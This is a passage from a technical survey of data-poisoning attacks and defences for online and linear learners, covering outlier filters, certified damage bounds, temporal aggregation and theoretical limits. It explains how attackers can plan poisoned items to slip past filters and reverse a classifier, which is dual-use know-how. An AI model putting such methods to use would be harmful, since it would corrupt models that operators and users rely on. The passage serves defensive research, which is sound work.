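A loose filter barely affects this attacker. Even a cap of 0.6 raises his squared cost by only 19%, but with a cap slightly below 0.57 he can't reach the goal on any budget. Over a longer run, he can also hold d no higher than the cap. A cap below 0.5 therefore prevents him from reversing a classifier, however small his weight C on the perturbation cost.

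The trusted estimate is hard for the operator to obtain, because an operator who could check every label this accurately would have little need for the labels. Real filters therefore rely on cruder statistics.

### Attacks that ignore the filter

If the filter rejects an item, the learner skips that update. An attacker who doesn't know about the cap of 0.6 and follows the uncapped schedule loses his last five actions, which are the most influential, so the model stays at d = 0.29, where it was after 15 steps. If he trims the actions above 0.6 to the cap and leaves the others unchanged, d reaches 0.42. It reaches 0.5 only if he replans the whole schedule around the cap.

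An operator who tests the filter against the first attack would therefore overestimate its protection. This has happened with real filters. In 2018, Koh and colleagues developed attacks that broke several defences based on removing outliers from fixed datasets.

### Four filters for online learners

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, tests filters against attackers who know the rule and insert only items that will pass. The learner is a logistic regression classifier that updates after every item. The study analyses four defences:

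- The norm filter rejects items whose feature vector is too long.
- The labelling oracle lets the attacker supply features, but a person or program outside his control supplies the label.
- The centroid filter rejects items too far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter also measures the distance from the class average, but only along the line that connects the averages of the two classes.

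The last two use averages from clean data that the attacker can't alter.

Each item moves this learner's parameters in the direction of its features, or in the opposite direction if its label is negative. To move the model towards a target, the attacker needs permitted items that push that way. The norm filter always permits some, because it restricts length but not direction. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that in that case a simple attack gets close to any target, with a number of items that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. But if every permitted item pushes away from the target, the attacker can't reach it with any number of items. The centroid and slab filters can create either situation, depending on the threshold and the target.

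Rejecting large items can leave the attacker with the ones he needs most, because an item that a logistic regression model already classifies confidently hardly changes its parameters. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wants to move a single parameter from 0.5 to 1 with a learning rate of 1, and one item with a feature value of 1.63 is enough. He would need at least eight items if they all had a value of 10, and at least 551 if they all had a value of 20.

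The first experiments judged the final model. The attacker placed all his items at the end of the stream and aimed for the reverse of the clean model:

| Dataset | Features | Clean training items | Inserted items | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 400 | 80 | 0.05 |
| Film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.01 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Bags and sandals | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

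With loose thresholds, the attacks designed for online learning turned the model almost completely towards the target in most cases. An attack designed for fixed datasets did little, even in the best of 100 random orderings of its items. The norm filter was the weakest defence. The slab filter was potentially the strongest, since it could block the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean items.

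With tight thresholds, the attacks sometimes fell short even where success was theoretically possible, because they progressed too slowly. When permitted items are small, the number the attacker needs is roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, so a rate of 0.01 requires about 100 times as many items as a rate of 1. When Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri raised the learning rate to 1, the attacks reached the target in these cases but still failed where the theory ruled out success. A low learning rate therefore only delays the attack, and an attacker with more items could still succeed.

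A second set of experiments counted errors throughout training. The attacker controlled a random 10% of the positions in streams of 400 or 1,000 items and didn't know future data. Error rates were mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean items, because tighter filters also removed useful data. The slab filter was the most effective on every dataset and still kept errors low when the attacker controlled 20% of the stream.

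The attacker's success also depended on how hard the task was to learn. On film reviews, weak filters let him cause more errors than the number of poisoned items he added, while on the breast cancer data clean items quickly undid the damage. Two constructed examples show how large this difference can be. In both, the attacker may add one item for every ten clean ones, and the learner's only defence is a norm filter. In the first, the data has a single feature, and he can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean items. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and each clean item gives the learner information about only one. He can then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean items, because one poisoned item can damage 1,000 features at once and a clean item repairs only one.

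The task-to-task check Hu and Duan proposed for continual learning is also a filter, but it compares neighbouring tasks with each other rather than with a clean reference.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proven bound on the damage from any attack within a stated budget. Experiments can't provide this guarantee because they only test known attacks, and a better one may exist. For example, if the linear learner starts clean and its labels can never move more than 40% of the way to the target, d can never exceed 0.4, whatever the attacker's schedule.

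A certificate may overestimate the damage, because the exact worst case is often too hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who changes training labels to alter one prediction, such as a loan applicant who wants approval. Even for linear classifiers, finding the smallest number of labels the attacker must change is NP-complete, so the paper approximates it. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on that number, and a certificate gives a lower limit.

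### A bound for attackers who adapt

In 2025 Bose and colleagues published what they believe to be the first general method for certifying learners against attackers who watch the model and react. As in their mean-estimation example, each item comes from the attacker with probability ε, and they measure damage as an average over an endless attack. The attacker knows the learner's whole history and can choose any item in an allowed set, which represents the effect of filtering or rescaling the inputs. In their classification tasks, the set contains every item whose feature vector has length at most 1.

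It would be impossible to check every strategy such an attacker could follow. Bose and colleagues avoid this with a function W that assigns a number to every possible model. Over an endless run, the rises and falls of W cancel out. Adding the expected change in W to the damage at each step therefore leaves the long-run average unchanged, and an average can't exceed its largest possible term:

average damage ≤ maximum of [damage(θ) + expected W(next model) − W(θ)]

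The maximum is over all models θ and all allowed items. It involves only one training step but limits every strategy. The inequality holds for any W, so the operator can search for the W that gives the lowest bound.

The linear learner shows how much the choice matters. Let ε be 0.05 and η be 0.1, cap actions at 1, and use d itself as the damage. With W = kd, the expression in brackets is

d + 0.1k(0.05a − d)

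Setting k = 0 gives an uninformative bound of 1, and k = 5 gives 0.525. With k = 10, the terms in d cancel, and the bound is 0.05. An attacker who always uses a = 1 achieves an average of exactly 0.05, so this certificate can't be improved. The best k equals 1/η, which is also the weight that a greedy attacker should put on the next model, because both measure the total future value of a unit of movement.

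Bose and colleagues search only among quadratic functions W in their applications. For a learner that estimates a mean, this gives a convex problem that standard software can solve. Linear classifiers are harder because the update depends on whether the model already classifies the item by a wide enough margin. Bose and colleagues replace this yes-or-no condition for clean items with a number between 0 and 1, which keeps the bound valid but can loosen it.

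They tested the method on three kinds of task:

- estimating a mean in 20 dimensions
- telling apart two classes of images from MNIST, FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10
- predicting how people rated a language model's answers for helpfulness and correctness, using the HelpSteer dataset

The image and rating tasks used linear models on 30 features extracted by a pretrained network. For the image tasks, ε ranged from 1% to 5%, and Bose and colleagues compared the certificates with two gradient-based attacks and one that flipped labels. The attacks always did less damage than the certified bound. The true worst case lies between the two, and the gap could be due to a loose certificate or weak attacks.

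Operators can also use certificates to choose a learner's settings. Bose and colleagues picked the learning rate and regularisation strength that gave the best combination of clean performance and certified damage on four pairs of digits, then used these settings for a fifth pair. In the rating task, poorly chosen settings had worse certificates and left the learner vulnerable to actual attacks.

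Their defence for estimating a mean adds random noise to each update, and they report much lower error under attack with the noise than without it. But in their formula for the certificate, more noise can only raise the bound. An attacker who pushes the estimate in one fixed direction also moves its average just as far with the noise as without it, and the noise adds further error. The reported benefit may therefore depend on the attack used in the simulation.

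### Certificates for attackers who act once

Most earlier certificates assume an attacker who changes a dataset once, before training, with a budget usually set as a number or share of items. Bose and colleagues' attacker can instead act at every step, indefinitely. The methods for one-time attackers also cover more kinds of learner. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies learners that train by gradient steps against both attackers who make limited changes and those who insert arbitrary items. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) extends work on certificates for backdoors.

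*Abstract Gradient Training* assumes an attacker who knows the data, the starting parameters and every setting of the learner. If nothing in training is random, this attacker can calculate in advance how the model will respond, so reacting to the model during training gives no advantage.

Waiting to see each batch before acting helps an attacker who can't predict the data. In the earlier stream where half the batches have an influence of 0.5 and half have 1.5, an attacker with an average squared action of 0.20 can hold d at 0.45 if it must act before seeing the batches, and at 0.5 if it sees each batch first. A certificate of 0.45 would therefore be correct only for the attacker who must act before seeing the batches.

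*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that letting an attacker see the sample can make learning impossible. It compares an oblivious attacker, who can alter only the distribution that generates the data, with an adaptive one, who sees the sample before changing it. Some families of distributions are learnable from clean samples but not when an adaptive attacker can add items. This attacker acts only once, so "adaptive" here means that he sees the sample, not that he reacts repeatedly.

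### Budgets measured in time

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, by Wang and Feizi, certifies robustness to attacks whose budget limits either their earliness (how long before the end of data collection they start) or their duration. Within that time, the attacker can insert or remove any number of items. He can't backdate them, but he could block a genuine item and upload it later.

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier in each period on the data from the last n periods. The latest k classifiers then vote on every prediction. An attack that began τ periods ago can have affected only the last τ classifiers, so the operator can check whether the votes from older classifiers are enough to preserve the prediction.

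Suppose the operator trains one classifier a month on that month's data and lets the latest 24 vote. If all 24 agree and ties go to the original answer, an attack that began within the last 12 months can't change the prediction, even if it replaced all of those months' data. The linear learner lacks this protection, because seven fully poisoned steps at the end push it more than halfway to the target.

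Training each classifier on more data weakens the guarantee against short attacks. If each one trains on six months of data, one poisoned month affects six classifiers. An attack of duration τ can then change τ + 5 votes, and the longest attack that 24 unanimous classifiers can withstand falls from 12 months to 7.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. They used the first 36 months only for training and the remaining 35 for both testing and further training. A classifier trained on only the latest month was 54.09% accurate, compared with 53.15% for one trained on the latest 12 months. Accuracy changed much more in some categories. With more months of data, it fell from 59% to 26% for world news but rose from 52% to 62% for travel.

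With 24 monthly classifiers, a sizeable share of correct predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The duration figures are lower because an attacker limited only by duration can choose to poison the months in which the classifiers gave the correct answer the most support. Using more classifiers made predictions much safer and lowered accuracy only slightly.

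Bose and colleagues classify this defence as one against attackers who act once. But the counting argument holds for any data in the affected months, so the guarantee should also cover an attacker who studies each new classifier before continuing, provided that the attack doesn't change what honest users submit in other months. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who starts more than a year early and keeps going.

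### The best possible defence against a targeted attack

Other theoretical work examines how well any learner could do against poisoning, given unlimited computing time. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who wants to cause an error on one particular item. The attacker sees that item and the whole training set, then changes a fraction ε of the training items.

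The answer depends on the complexity of the class of models the learner can choose from. The usual measure is the VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers that use a single threshold on one number, V is 1. If some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order Vε, as Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022. The agnostic case makes no such assumption and measures the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best model in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee is of order

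√(Vε)

apart from logarithmic factors. With V = 10 and 0.01% of the data poisoned, the two expressions give 0.1% and 3.2%, if the constants are ignored. Removing 99% of the poison would cut the first to a hundredth but the second only to a tenth. More data doesn't help if the poisoned fraction stays the same: for every learner, there is a data distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

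To reach this rate, the learner has to make random choices. Suppose it sees a million tosses of a fair coin and has to predict the next one. No learner can be right more than 50% of the time. If the learner predicts whichever side came up more often, an attacker who knows the next toss can make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time by changing at most 1,000 tosses, or 0.1% of them. The number of heads is usually within 1,000 of half a million, so the attacker can nearly always reverse the majority.

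Suppose the learner draws 1,000 of the tosses at random and follows their majority. On average, the sample includes only one of the attacker's changes, and one change matters only if the vote is almost tied. The attacker raises the error by about 2.5 percentage points, close to √0.001, or 3.2%. A smaller sample would be harder to attack but worse at detecting a coin that really is biased.

For more general classes, the learner chooses a model at random, with probability proportional to e^(−s × training error). A large s favours the most accurate models. Among m models, the random choice adds at most (ln m)/s to the expected training error. The attacker can change each model's training error by at most ε, which shifts the learner's predictions by an amount of order sε. The two effects balance when s = √((ln m)/ε), where each is of order √(ε ln m). Chornomaz and colleagues extend this to infinite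 classes by first selecting a finite set of representative models, which replaces ln m with V, up to logarithmic factors.

The same guarantee is possible even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before changing the data. The proof that deterministic learners fail does not apply here, even though a learner with known random numbers behaves like a deterministic one. That proof relies on a data distribution designed for the particular learner, and here the distribution is fixed before the learner draws its random numbers.

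These results describe how the error scales but don't yet give operators a useful certificate. The proven upper bound on the excess error, 36√(Vε) × ln(e/(Vε)), falls below 100% only when Vε is less than about four in a million.
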